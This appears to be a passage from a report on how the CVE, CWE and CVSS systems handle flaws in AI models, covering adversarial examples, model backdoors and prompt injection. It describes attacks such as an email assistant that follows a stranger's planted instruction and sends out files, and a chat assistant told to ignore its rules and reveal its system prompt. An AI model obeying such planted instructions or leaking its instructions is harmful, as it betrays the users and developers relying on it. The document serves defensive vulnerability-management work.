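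Rule 7.1.3 allowed a CNA to accept a report if the flaw had a negative impact. Many classifiers are never attacked, so the flaw does them no harm. Spring and colleagues thought at least some systems would probably suffer a security impact, and they considered that enough. Their case for calling the flaw a vulnerability relied on rules 7.1.2 and 7.1.3 and the discretion the program gave CNAs.

### One identifier or many

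A CNA also has to decide how many vulnerabilities to count. Two problems generally get separate identifiers if somebody can fix one without fixing the other. Two web browsers that each have their own buffer overflow get two identifiers, while products that contain the same faulty code share one. A flaw in an algorithm fits neither case well, because two companies can write their own code for the algorithm and both inherit the flaw.

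Rule 7.2.5 dealt with flaws that products inherit from a shared function or specification. If the function or specification could be used securely, each implementation that failed to do so got its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covered them all. A CNA that couldn't tell whether secure use was possible was to assign several.

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, is an example of a method that can be used securely. It stores only a limited number of digits, so small rounding errors are unavoidable. A program that starts at zero and keeps adding 0.1 until the total is exactly 0.3 may never stop, because the stored total slightly overshoots 0.3. An attacker who can trigger that loop can freeze the program. But programmers know about these errors, and a secure coding standard for C explains how to avoid the problems they cause. When a program mishandles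 the errors, the vulnerability belongs to that program. Spring and colleagues give CVE-2006-6499 as an example.

MD5 is the precedent for giving an algorithm a single CVE identifier. Two files that share an MD5 fingerprint on one system share it on every system, however carefully programmers implement the algorithm, so CVE-2004-2761 is enough to describe the flaw. Developers can respond by moving to a stronger algorithm.

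Spring and colleagues grouped gradient descent with MD5 because nobody knew a secure way to train a model using gradient descent. Floating-point numbers are different, because programmers know how to handle them safely. Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules required one identifier for the algorithm, not one for each product.

A single identifier required that there be no secure option, but Spring and colleagues showed only that nobody had found one. A cautious CNA could have treated this as uncertain and assigned several identifiers. The answer also depends on how broadly the CNA describes the function. Gradient descent has secure uses, such as fitting the tomato classifier that looks only at average redness. To justify a single identifier, a CNA would have to describe the function more narrowly, perhaps as training an image classifier for average accuracy and then exposing it to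 attackers.

Two of the rules also conflicted when a CNA was uncertain. If it didn't know whether two problems could be fixed separately, rule 7.2.3 favoured one identifier, because splitting a record later is easier than merging two. If it didn't know whether the method could be used securely, rule 7.2.5 favoured several. Both uncertainties apply to gradient descent. A company can make its own model more resistant without waiting for others, but it can't remove the weakness that all the models share.

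Giving an algorithm a single identifier would add little work. Spring and colleagues estimated that numbering algorithms would add only a small percentage to the 20,000 or so identifiers that CNAs were assigning each year. For a protocol, a single identifier also makes clear that the standards body is responsible for the repair, but nobody has that responsibility for gradient descent. Separate identifiers would require far more records, but each would lead to a company that can retrain or withdraw a model.

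A single identifier could also be assigned to the wrong thing. Spring and colleagues proposed that distinct algorithms should get distinct identifiers, even if they have the same type of flaw. But different training procedures can produce the same logistic regression model. An identifier for gradient descent would cover a company's model only until the company switched to another procedure, though the resulting model would be just as easy to attack.

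The remaining rules were easier to meet. CERT/CC's scope as a CNA covered vulnerabilities it coordinates, and the advisory was already public. The affected product had to be licensable or publicly available, and gradient descent qualified because anyone can use it, although it has no licence. Spring and colleagues concluded that, by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to deserve a CVE identifier.

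### Why several analysts disagreed

When Spring and colleagues discussed this with the analysts at CERT/CC, several participants, including some of the paper's authors, still preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness, such as a CWE entry.

A recurring concern was that nobody owns the algorithm. Patent law was of limited help because a company can generally patent a specific model for a specific purpose but not an algorithm such as logistic regression. There was also no standards body to act as the owner, so Spring and colleagues could not settle the question to their satisfaction.

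Another concern was that exposure is uneven, since attackers can reach the inputs of some models trained with gradient descent but not others. This alone is a weak reason to refuse an identifier, because the same is true of ordinary software. A flaw in a library gets an identifier even though some programs that contain the library never call the faulty part. The concern is stronger for gradient descent because so many unrelated systems use it that a single identifier gives a deployer very little information about any one of them.

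The analysts also worried about organisations that must promptly fix every vulnerability with a CVE identifier. If a government agency with such a policy ran 20 systems containing neural networks, all 20 would have a known vulnerability on the day the identifier appeared. No patch exists, so the agency would have to shut down all 20 or grant itself exceptions. The best available remedy was defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model, and many analysts thought this remedy suited a weakness better than a vulnerability.

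This is the most persuasive of their reasons, but it is an objection to how organisations use CVE identifiers and doesn't show that the flaw fails to qualify for one. Rule 7.4.8 told CNAs to consider only the assignment rules when deciding, which seems to exclude an argument about other people's patching policies. An agency could also change its policy to accept a documented mitigation when no fix exists. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. They thought it unclear whether the program should change its rules or the analysts should change their intuitions.

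### The rules in force in 2026

Version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 on 8 August 2024 (CVE Program, 2024). The current version, 4.2.0, dates from 25 August 2026. The steps that decided the 2020 case compare as follows.

| Situation | 2020 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier calls it a vulnerability | CNAs must accept this | CNAs should agree |
| It violates a security policy | CNAs should treat it as a vulnerability | It fits the program's definition of a vulnerability |
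| It has a negative security impact | CNAs may treat it as a vulnerability | CNAs should not accept a flaw without such an impact |
| A secure way to use the function exists | One identifier per vulnerable implementation | The same, for each known vulnerable implementation |
| No secure way exists | One identifier | One identifier |
| The CNA is uncertain whether a secure way exists | Several identifiers | Several identifiers |

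The CVE Program now has a definition of a vulnerability, and an algorithm can still qualify for an identifier. The first half of the definition, "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product", suits the analysts who preferred a category. On that wording, brittle training looks like the weakness, and each badly exposed model looks like an instance of it. But the second half repeats CERT/CC's broader definition, which covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. The program also cites MD5's identifier in rule 4.1.13 as an example of how advances in computing power can turn an existing algorithm into a vulnerability.

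A change to the rule on detection matters more for some classifiers. The CVE Program's 2025 rules advised CNAs not to count detection bypass as a vulnerability unless a product failed to detect a specific pattern it claimed to detect. Under rule 4.1.6 of the 2026 version, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The mail filter would probably fall under this rule. It catches 99% of ordinary malicious attachments, so it is hard to call fundamentally ineffective, and an attacker who gets five past it has only bypassed an imperfect detector. The rule applies less naturally to a face recogniser that unlocks a door, because misleading it gives the attacker new access, which is one of the CVE Program's examples of a security impact. VU#425163 covers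 both kinds of system, so a CNA would now find it harder to treat the advisory as a single vulnerability.

Other rules make it harder to refuse an identifier. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the fact that a product uses artificial intelligence or machine learning. It should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, which weakens the argument from defence in depth. If it can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This is close to the purpose Spring and colleagues had in mind.

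The lack of an owner doesn't prevent a decision. For a flaw that is already public, the CNA with the most appropriate scope has 72 hours to respond to a request. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

The CVE record is more awkward because it has to name at least one affected product. Spring and colleagues worked through the assignment rules but did not discuss this requirement. A CNA could try to list gradient descent itself as the product, with no supplier or version, but that would meet the requirement only on a generous reading, and scanning software would have nothing to match it against. The CNA could instead name one well-known image classifier, but readers might think the flaw was confined to it. MD5 has an identifier, but that doesn't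 settle whether an algorithm can get one now, because the CVE program does not apply rule changes to existing records.

The 2026 rules still allow a CVE identifier for an algorithm, and they still call for a single identifier if there is no secure way to use the algorithm. A CNA could therefore defend assigning one to the gradient descent flaw. But the rules don't clearly require this, since the CNA could reasonably say that gradient descent has secure uses and assign identifiers to the vulnerable products instead. The same was true in 2020, when Spring and colleagues treated the absence of a known secure method as proof that none existed.

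### Prompt injection under the same rules

The 2026 rules do not mention prompt injection, so a CNA would have to apply their general wording. Much depends on the application, which could be an email assistant that reads a user's messages and can forward files, or a tool that scores CVs, as in the National Cyber Security Centre's example.

No supplier can speak for next-token prediction or gradient descent, but each product that uses them has a supplier. If the assistant's maker says that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. The assistant's security policy is also simpler than the mail filter's, which depends on an error rate. A stranger's email must not cause the assistant to send out the user's files, and one successful attack violates that policy.

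The security impact is clear for the assistant, because the stranger gains access to files. With the CV scorer, the applicant changes a result that the recruiter relies on, which damages the integrity of the information. A CNA would probably accept this too, though it is a closer case. A scorer that the recruiter built for private use would not normally get an identifier, because CNAs should not assign them to products that were never publicly available.

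Rule 4.1.6 could cause confusion here because it covers attempts to bypass either imperfect detection or imperfect protections against attack. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails is such a protection, so finding a phrase that gets past the training should not count as a vulnerability on that ground alone. But the assistant's maker also chose to let a model that reads strangers' emails forward files without anyone's approval, which is a separate problem and a better candidate for an identifier.

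The number of identifiers again depends on whether the function can be used securely. Reading untrusted text with a language model can be done securely for many purposes. The assistant's maker can remove its ability to forward files, or require the user to approve each transfer after seeing the file and the recipient. Rule 4.2.14 then calls for a separate identifier for each known vulnerable product, as it would for SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent.

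If the function is to let a model act freely on whatever a stranger writes, there is no known secure way to do it, and a CNA could argue for a single identifier. The CV scorer is closer to this case. The applicant wants to change the score itself, so taking away the scorer's other powers would not help. The recruiter could have a person read every application, but would then have little use for the score.

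Separate identifiers seem better for products like the email assistant. Each maker can repair its own product without waiting for the others, and each record can name a supplier and a fixed version. The identifiers would then work much as they do for PageTurner, although language models would remain just as easy to confuse.

This works only if CNAs assign identifiers to flaws in the product's design and not to each successful attack. Suppose the maker trains the model to ignore one reported phrase but doesn't change what the assistant is able to do. A week later, someone rewords the phrase and the assistant sends the files out again. Under rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, or it may keep using the existing identifier. Since attackers could keep rewording the phrase indefinitely, the CNA would do better to keep the existing identifier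 and leave the record open until the maker changes what the assistant can do without permission.

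## Weakness categories and the dispute over identifiers for AI models

Some of the CERT/CC analysts who opposed a CVE identifier for gradient descent wanted to record the flaw as a type of weakness, which would cover every affected product but identify none of them. Another possibility is to give an identifier to each trained model rather than the algorithm, since a model at least has an owner and a version. These identifiers would specify exactly what is affected, but there are a great many models.

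### Naming the type of weakness

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE publishes, is a hierarchy with ten very general "pillars" at the top and more specific types below them. Spring and colleagues loosely describe a CWE entry as a way someone might accidentally introduce a weakness.

By 2020, MITRE had published one entry on attacks against machine learning, CWE-1039, "Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations". The title covers any system that recognises things automatically and copes badly with inputs that someone has altered to mislead it, regardless of how the developer trained the system. CWE-1039 therefore fits the evidence better than CERT/CC's advisory on gradient descent, because attackers can also mislead decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which don't use gradient descent.

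Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The wording follows older entries for attacks such as SQL injection, which developers can prevent by neutralising the input properly, so it suggests that a more careful developer would have avoided the problem. But nobody knows how to neutralise input reliably for a large language model (LLM). The title is fair to the maker of an email assistant that can forward files without permission, but less fair to the maker of a tool that scores CVs, who has no equivalent of a parameterised query. The word "inadequate" in CWE-1039 raises a similar difficulty. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner had defended it, so no product's handling of adversarial inputs was fully adequate.

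CWE is mainly useful to engineers before they release a product. Cisco, which bought a company that helps lead the CWE working group on AI, says that engineers who understand a weakness can reduce it before they deploy a model. An entry can also list publicly reported vulnerabilities in real products as "observed examples". The working group has added AI-related examples to the entries for SQL injection and two other long-established weaknesses, showing that AI products have ordinary bugs too.

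A hospital that runs an image classifier can't use CWE-1039 to find out whether its classifier is at risk, because the entry's observed examples are only illustrations, not a list of affected products and versions. The entry also doesn't make anyone responsible for a repair or set a deadline for one. US federal patching rules depend on CVE identifiers, so CWE-1039 doesn't require an agency to shut down its neural networks over a flaw that has no patch, but this also makes the entry easy to ignore.

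A category can still lead to repairs when the people who read it can make them. Website owners, for example, work largely from CWE and from a top-ten list of risks by OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security. Spring and colleagues point out that nine of the ten risks on the list they examined would not normally get CVE identifiers. Many of those risks come from how a site is set up, so its owner can correct them. Someone who buys an image classifier, however, usually can't retrain it to correct a weakness.

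### What other catalogues record

Several other catalogues describe attacks on AI. *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran, mentions OWASP's separate list for language models, which includes prompt injection and poisoned training data. It also mentions MITRE ATLAS, which maps the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goal and access.

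The catalogues overlap but serve different purposes. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the email assistant follows it and sends out the user's files. The catalogues could record this as follows.

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | What it could record here |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A type of weakness in a product | Improper neutralisation of text used in a prompt |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use | Planting an instruction where a model will read it |
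| OWASP list for language models | A risk that developers should prioritise | Prompt injection |
| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack | Indirect prompt injection |
| CVE | A vulnerability, normally in one product | The affected versions of this assistant |

The first four entries would be identical for a rival assistant with the same weakness. They help people discuss the flaw in the method, but only the CVE record identifies which software a deployer should replace.

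Catalogues of weakness types can also become outdated. By 2020, researchers at Microsoft and Harvard had listed 11 ways someone might deliberately make a machine learning system fail, including stealing a model and planting a hidden behaviour in it. Spring and colleagues thought these were best understood as candidates for CWE entries. CWE-1039 matched one of them, which left at least ten to define. Prompt injection was not on the list, since nobody used the term until 2022.

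### An identifier for a shirt

Spring and colleagues also considered what would happen if trained models had CVE identifiers. Their example was a T-shirt pattern, designed by other researchers, that hid its wearer from YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, two object detectors (models that find and label the things in a picture). The researchers had attacked versions trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, but had not said exactly which trained copies they used. Spring and colleagues inferred from the details that the ready-trained versions in two popular software packages were vulnerable, and they called the hypothetical identifier "CVE-tee".

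A trained model suits the CVE system better than an algorithm does, because it is distributed as a file, has a version, and can stay in use for years. The YOLOv2 model, for example, had been available since 2016. CVE-2019-8760 may be a precedent. It identifies a vulnerability in Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking a phone by recognising its owner's face, which Apple said it fixed by improving the machine learning models. Apple did not publish the details, and the record is for Apple's product, so this is more a precedent for repairing a model in response to a CVE identifier than for assigning an identifier to the model itself.

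The main benefit of CVE-tee would be better advice. An advisory on gradient descent can only list where a defence might go, such as the camera, the model's surroundings or the software that acts on its output. With CVE-tee, a building manager who uses one of the detectors to spot intruders would know to worry about printed clothing. Spring and colleagues suggest that such a user could require everyone to wear a uniform. Another option is to switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images, since a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed shirt.

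Most of this advice comes from knowing about the shirt and how people use the detector. Infrared cameras, for example, would make the attack harder whichever detector the manager had bought. A public description of the attack could include the same advice without an identifier. The identifier would also let the manager learn that the warning applies to the detector in the building, provided someone had recorded which detector that was.

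Finding the affected models would be difficult. Programmers had written several versions of Faster R-CNN for different software packages, and other people had trained or adapted their own copies. An analyst can search programs for the same faulty lines of code, but a model has no faulty line to look for. Suppose a laboratory publishes a detector and 200 companies each retrain it slightly on their own pictures. The shirt may fool 150 of the new detectors and fail against 50, and someone would have to test all 200 to learn which ones it fools.

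Spring and colleagues expected several orders of magnitude more identifiers for models than for algorithms, but no more than several hundred a year. Even 500 a year would be about 1% of the 48,171 CVE identifiers that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported for 2025. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with their statement that every machine learning system would have open identifiers on release, unless a model gets one only after somebody publishes a specific attack on it. In that case the identifiers would partly reflect which models researchers like to study, and an obscure detector with no identifier might be as easy to fool as YOLOv2.

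The identifiers would also stay open indefinitely. A developer could retrain a detector to recognise people in the printed shirt, but an attacker could then design another shirt. Spring and colleagues saw some value in permanently open identifiers as a warning to think carefully before using a model where security matters. However, if every detector has an open identifier, buyers can't use the identifiers to choose between detectors. Researchers might also see an identifier as a mark against their work and stop sharing their models. Spring and colleagues thought the two communities could still learn to cooperate, as security specialists and makers of medical devices had begun to do.

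### Whether a model can be at fault

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against identifiers for models. Ding (2025) summarised the post in *CVE Allocation* that September. NVIDIA says that most proposed identifiers for models describe one of three things. Some describe bugs in the surrounding software, such as a program that runs malicious code hidden in a model file when it loads the file, in which case the identifier belongs to that program. Others describe tampering with data or weights before they reach the user, which NVIDIA would leave mainly to supply chain security. The rest describe what NVIDIA calls statistical behaviours of models, including memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial examples.

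NVIDIA argues that these behaviours are not vulnerabilities in the model, and compares them to blind SQL injection. In that attack, someone sends crafted queries to a website and works out the contents of its database one bit at a time. The database answers each query as designed, but the website's developer made the mistake of letting a stranger's text reach it as a command. NVIDIA says that a model that misreads an altered stop sign is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application around it has failed to detect or limit hostile inputs.

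NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether an identifier should apply to a model. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because the common attacks work on machine learning systems as a class. Its one exception is a model whose training data someone has poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. In that case, the resulting file of weights may deserve an identifier.

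The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks, because an application developer can't protect a model from hostile input as completely as a parameterised query protects a database. The developer can make an email assistant safer by limiting what the model is allowed to do. But if the product depends entirely on the model's answer, as with a face recogniser that unlocks a door, there may be little the developer can limit.

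If working as trained ruled out an identifier, a model with a backdoor could not have one either, because it also applies its parameters exactly as trained. Yet NVIDIA accepts that such a model might deserve an identifier. PageTurner, the document viewer with the buffer overflow, also ran exactly as its code specified. Both products are faulty because they don't behave as their owners or users wanted. NVIDIA says the CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the current definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy.

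NVIDIA's question about uniqueness is much more useful because it distinguishes backdoors from ordinary susceptibility to adversarial examples. Only certain files contain a backdoor, so a user can solve the problem by replacing an infected file with a clean one. If ordinary susceptibility had an identifier, a user who looked for a replacement would find one with the same flaw. By this test, the quirks that Crawford and colleagues found in single sets of weights might also qualify for identifiers, since retraining could remove them.

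The published case for identifiers starts from the practical problems of not having them. Zafran argues that if every researcher describes a method of poisoning data differently, companies find it harder to detect the attack or set deadlines for repairing its effects. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new standards on AI vulnerabilities within trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products and would probably benefit from having more vulnerabilities to track. Zafran's argument supports common names for types of attack, which CWE or ATLAS could supply, at least as well as it supports an identifier for each model.

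The case for giving models identifiers is stronger if a model is a versioned product, as Spring and colleagues describe it, and many developers build on it. Suppose a company called Larch publishes a language model, and 300 other companies build assistants on it. A researcher finds a kind of hidden instruction that works on Larch 2 almost every time but rarely works on competing models. Larch traces the problem to a mistake in its training data and releases Larch 2.1, which is no more vulnerable to these instructions than competing models are. If only applications can receive identifiers, CNAs may have to examine 300 products whose developers all need the same warning. With one identifier for Larch 2, all of those developers could learn that they need to move to version 2.1. The CVE system already works this way when many products share a faulty code library.

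Larch 2 would also pass NVIDIA's test, because the problem is specific to one model and has a repair. A model that can be misled by some unknown wording would not pass. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and the main difficulty is deciding when a model is unusually weak. Larch's researcher would have to test other models and keep rewording the attack after the repair. If version 2.1 refuses only the reported sentence, the identifier would lead 300 companies to believe they are safe when they are not.

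### The CVE Program's working group

The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran. By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). One member of the Board, which oversees the program, wanted the matter settled urgently. The member said that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might decide the scope of CVE for AI, and might do it inconsistently.

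The survey asked members for their opinions and for specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. It produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The group was also trying to agree on definitions of models, systems, architecture and parameters, and different uses of these terms may have caused some of the disagreement. For example, someone who thinks of "the model" as a chatbot on a website will find vulnerabilities in it that someone who thinks of it as a file of weights will not.

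The group meanwhile began writing guidance. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a document that would clarify when AI-related flaws should get identifiers and shape the program's messages to CNAs. A first draft of an "AI Playbook" was ready by the end of April, and the group was due to review it on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related CVE records. Tags would make these records easier to find and count, whatever the rules for creating them.

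The Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. It was for organisations that release products containing AI, and concentrated on prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the working group told the Board that most problems lie in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, but allows for exceptions. Board members wanted the guidance to distinguish precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

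The program may never have adopted the playbook. The Board's minutes for 7 and 21 January 2026 do not mention it. The omission is only weak evidence that the work had stopped, because the program's secretariat had complained in November that working groups were not consistently sending the Board updates. The program's current operational rules apply to products that use AI, but they do not mention prompt injection.

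Much of the program's attention had by then moved to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. In October 2025 the Board asked the AI working group to look at the growing number of poor reports, some produced with AI. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a four-hour public forum on vulnerability discovery with AI, where participants described more work at every stage from checking reports to repairing the flaws. This problem is urgent, but a program could solve it without working out how to handle a flaw in a trained model.

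Until the program gives clearer guidance, each CNA has to use its own judgement. There were more than 530 CNAs in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). One newcomer is the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with an AI security programme. It began with a narrow scope, according to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*. CNAs can disagree even about ordinary software. At its meeting on 7 January 2026, the Board discussed a case in which a vendor's CNA had not considered a reported problem a vulnerability, and another CNA had eventually published the record. Some participants said such decisions are hard when existing guidance doesn't clearly cover the situation. Existing guidance doesn't clearly cover flaws in AI models.

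### What existing identifiers name

CNAs have nevertheless assigned many identifiers for products that contain AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. To sort them, Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system placed each record in one of three groups: unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial records to the attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

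| Group | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records were therefore for ordinary flaws, such as a bug in a library that AI products use. Adversarial records became more common from 2024, but few covered some of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. These figures count only what people reported and CNAs accepted, so they can't show how common the attacks are. A weakness shared by thousands of classifiers isn't counted if nobody requests an identifier for any of them.

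The adversarial share is also sensitive to small sorting errors. If the system wrongly put one in every 400 of the other records into the adversarial group, those errors would make up about 320 of the group's 670 records. Maugeri recommends using more advanced language models in future and adding information from full advisories and related CWE entries. Adversarial records would still be a tiny part of the CVE list even if the sorting error were fairly large, though the exact percentage might change.

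CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a prompt injection record from November 2026. Its identifier, CVE-2026-126767, covers a product called OpsTree REMS up to version 1.0.0. A user with an account can tell the product's chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote, and can then use those instructions to design further attacks. VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA, assigned the identifier.

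The title and summary of the record identify the supplier, the product, the affected versions and even the address within the software that receives the chat messages, but not the language model behind the assistant. OpsTree could deal with the reported problem by keeping anything sensitive out of the system prompt, on the assumption that users will read it. Revealing the prompt would then do little harm, but the language model would be as easy to mislead as before. A company running a different assistant built on the same model would not find its product in this record, even if the same message worked on its assistant.

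The record's only link to the wider flaw is its CWE number, 1427. CIRCL lists 29 vulnerabilities with that number, and a developer could read them to learn how other products have failed. But the list covers only products that somebody has tested and reported, and only when the CNA chose that number. The developer's own assistant could have the same weakness and not appear on the list.

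## Scoring severity and finding the affected systems

An organisation that learns of a flaw has to decide how urgent it is and which of its systems it affects. Alder Software could help PageTurner's users with both, because the overflow had a severity score of 7.8 and affected versions 3.0 to 3.8. A flaw in a method has no version range, and the harm it can do depends on what each product uses the method for.

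### One flaw with scores of 10.0 and 3.1

A CVSS rating starts with a base score. According to FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, this score reflects the qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same in every user's environment, and assumes the "reasonable worst case impact". The organisation that maintains the product usually calculates this score.

Four of the eight questions in version 3.1 are about how easy the attack is: the attacker's position (attack vector, $AV$), the difficulty (attack complexity, $AC$), the account needed (privileges required, $PR$) and any action needed from another person (user interaction, $UI$). Three cover the damage to confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$). The last, scope, is whether the damage spreads from the vulnerable component to something outside its control.

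Every answer except the one about scope has a numerical weight. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the weights as follows:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$B = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

$$\text{Impact} = \begin{cases} 6.42\,B & \text{scope unchanged} \\ 7.52\,(B-0.029) - 3.25\,(B-0.02)^{15} & \text{scope changed} \end{cases}$$

To calculate the base score, the analyst adds exploitability and impact, then multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope has changed. The analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the base score is also zero.

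Suppose two companies use image classifiers with the same weakness to adversarial examples. One classifier steers a car, and an altered image could make the car leave its lane and crash. The other suggests tags for photographs, and someone with an ordinary account could upload an altered picture that gets the wrong tag.

| Question | Car's vision system | Photo-tagging service |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
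| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | Low (0.62) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | None (0) | None (0) |
| Integrity | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) |
| Availability | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| **Base score** | **10.0** | **3.1** |

For the car, $B$ is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.81, which gives an impact of 5.76. Exploitability is 3.89. Their sum multiplied by 1.08 is 10.4, so the score is capped at 10.0. For the photo service, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41, and exploitability is 1.62. They add up to 3.03, which rounds up to a score of 3.1.

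When Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent advisory in 2020, they gave the answers in the car's column. A single identifier for the algorithm would have covered the Tesla that changed lanes, so they had to count a crash as a possible result. They doubted that a score of 10.0 was reasonable, and noted that it is hard to define a reasonable worst case for an algorithm with so many uses. They suspected that CVSS was at fault. People who work with medical devices, robots and industrial control systems had already complained about it.

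The advisory itself has a base score of 0, so the same flaw has had both the lowest and the highest scores that CVSS allows. The zero means only that CERT/CC left every answer on the scoring form blank, but software that reads just the number could treat the flaw as harmless.

Some questions are hard to answer even for one product. In CVSS, "physical" is for attackers who touch the vulnerable component, and "network" is for components an attacker can reach over a network. Someone who puts stickers on a road neither touches the component nor reaches it over a network. Spring and colleagues chose "network" because an attacker could plausibly force a misclassification remotely in some systems. If an analyst chose "physical" for the car and kept the other answers, the score would fall from 10.0 to 7.3. The photo service's attack complexity is also debatable, since analysts using CVSS are supposed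 to assume that the attacker knows the target well. Changing it to "low" would raise the score from 3.1 to 4.3, which is still far below the car's.

Analysts also disagree about ordinary products, though usually by less. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares NIST's answers with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, for 32 vulnerabilities. The two organizations agreed on 237 of 256 answers (92.6%). HiddenLayer scored CVE-2024-24590 at 8.0 and NIST scored it at 8.8, because only HiddenLayer thought the attacker needed an account.

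CVSS does let a deployer replace the base answers with ones that fit its own environment, so the photo service could start from a published 10.0 and arrive at 3.1. But FIRST says that organisations typically publish only the base score, so each deployer would have to do this work itself. Unlike PageTurner's 7.8, a score for gradient descent would be useful only to deployers whose systems resemble the one the analyst had in mind. Version 4.0 has the same limitation, since FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* still defines the base group as constant across user environments.

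### Decision trees that start from the deployer

In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing the single score with decision trees that produce an action instead of a number. Their scheme, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses different trees for different people, because a vendor deciding whether to write a patch needs different information from a hospital deciding when to install it. Spring and colleagues recommended SSVC for machine learning flaws in 2020. Two of them had helped design it, but it suits those flaws well.

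CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out the tree for deployers, which has four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there at least a public method for doing so?
- How exposed is the system: small, controlled or open?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack?
- How much harm could it do to people's safety and to the organisation's work, from low to very high?

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" can mean pausing normal operations.

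Methods for making adversarial examples are public, so the first answer is the same for the car and the photo service. The car's exposure is open because anyone can reach a road, and its impact is very high because a crash could kill people. The result is "out-of-cycle", whether or not an attacker can automate the attack. If attackers were already causing crashes this way, the result would be "immediate". The photo service's exposure is controlled because users need accounts. Its impact is low and the attack is hard to automate, so the result is "defer". If anyone could upload pictures without an account, the result would be "scheduled".

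An advisory on a method could therefore answer the question about exploitation and leave the others to deployers. If a method of attack is public but no exploitation is known, there are 24 combinations of the other answers, of which two lead to "defer", 18 to "scheduled" and four to "out-of-cycle". This gives deployers a better idea of what to do than a score of 10.0 or 0, though each has to know its own system well enough to choose the right combination.

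The tree also assumes there is something to install. CERT/CC treats each decision as covering one remedy for one installed product, and expects the supplier to say which vulnerabilities each remedy addresses and which versions it fits. Nobody provides this information for gradient descent. When no remedy exists, CERT/CC says the deployer should either accept the risk or reduce it another way, such as by shutting down a service or adding controls.

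A mitigation can change the answers. Suppose the carmaker requires the driver to confirm every lane change, and this lowers the worst likely harm from very high to high. If attackers can't automate the attack, the result falls from "out-of-cycle" to "scheduled". CERT/CC warns that mitigations may not last or work as designed. Drivers, for example, could get into the habit of confirming without looking. The flaw can also return after a remedy. A developer that uses adversarial training to make its classifier more resistant could lose the improvement by leaving that step out of the next version.

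### A score for AI agents

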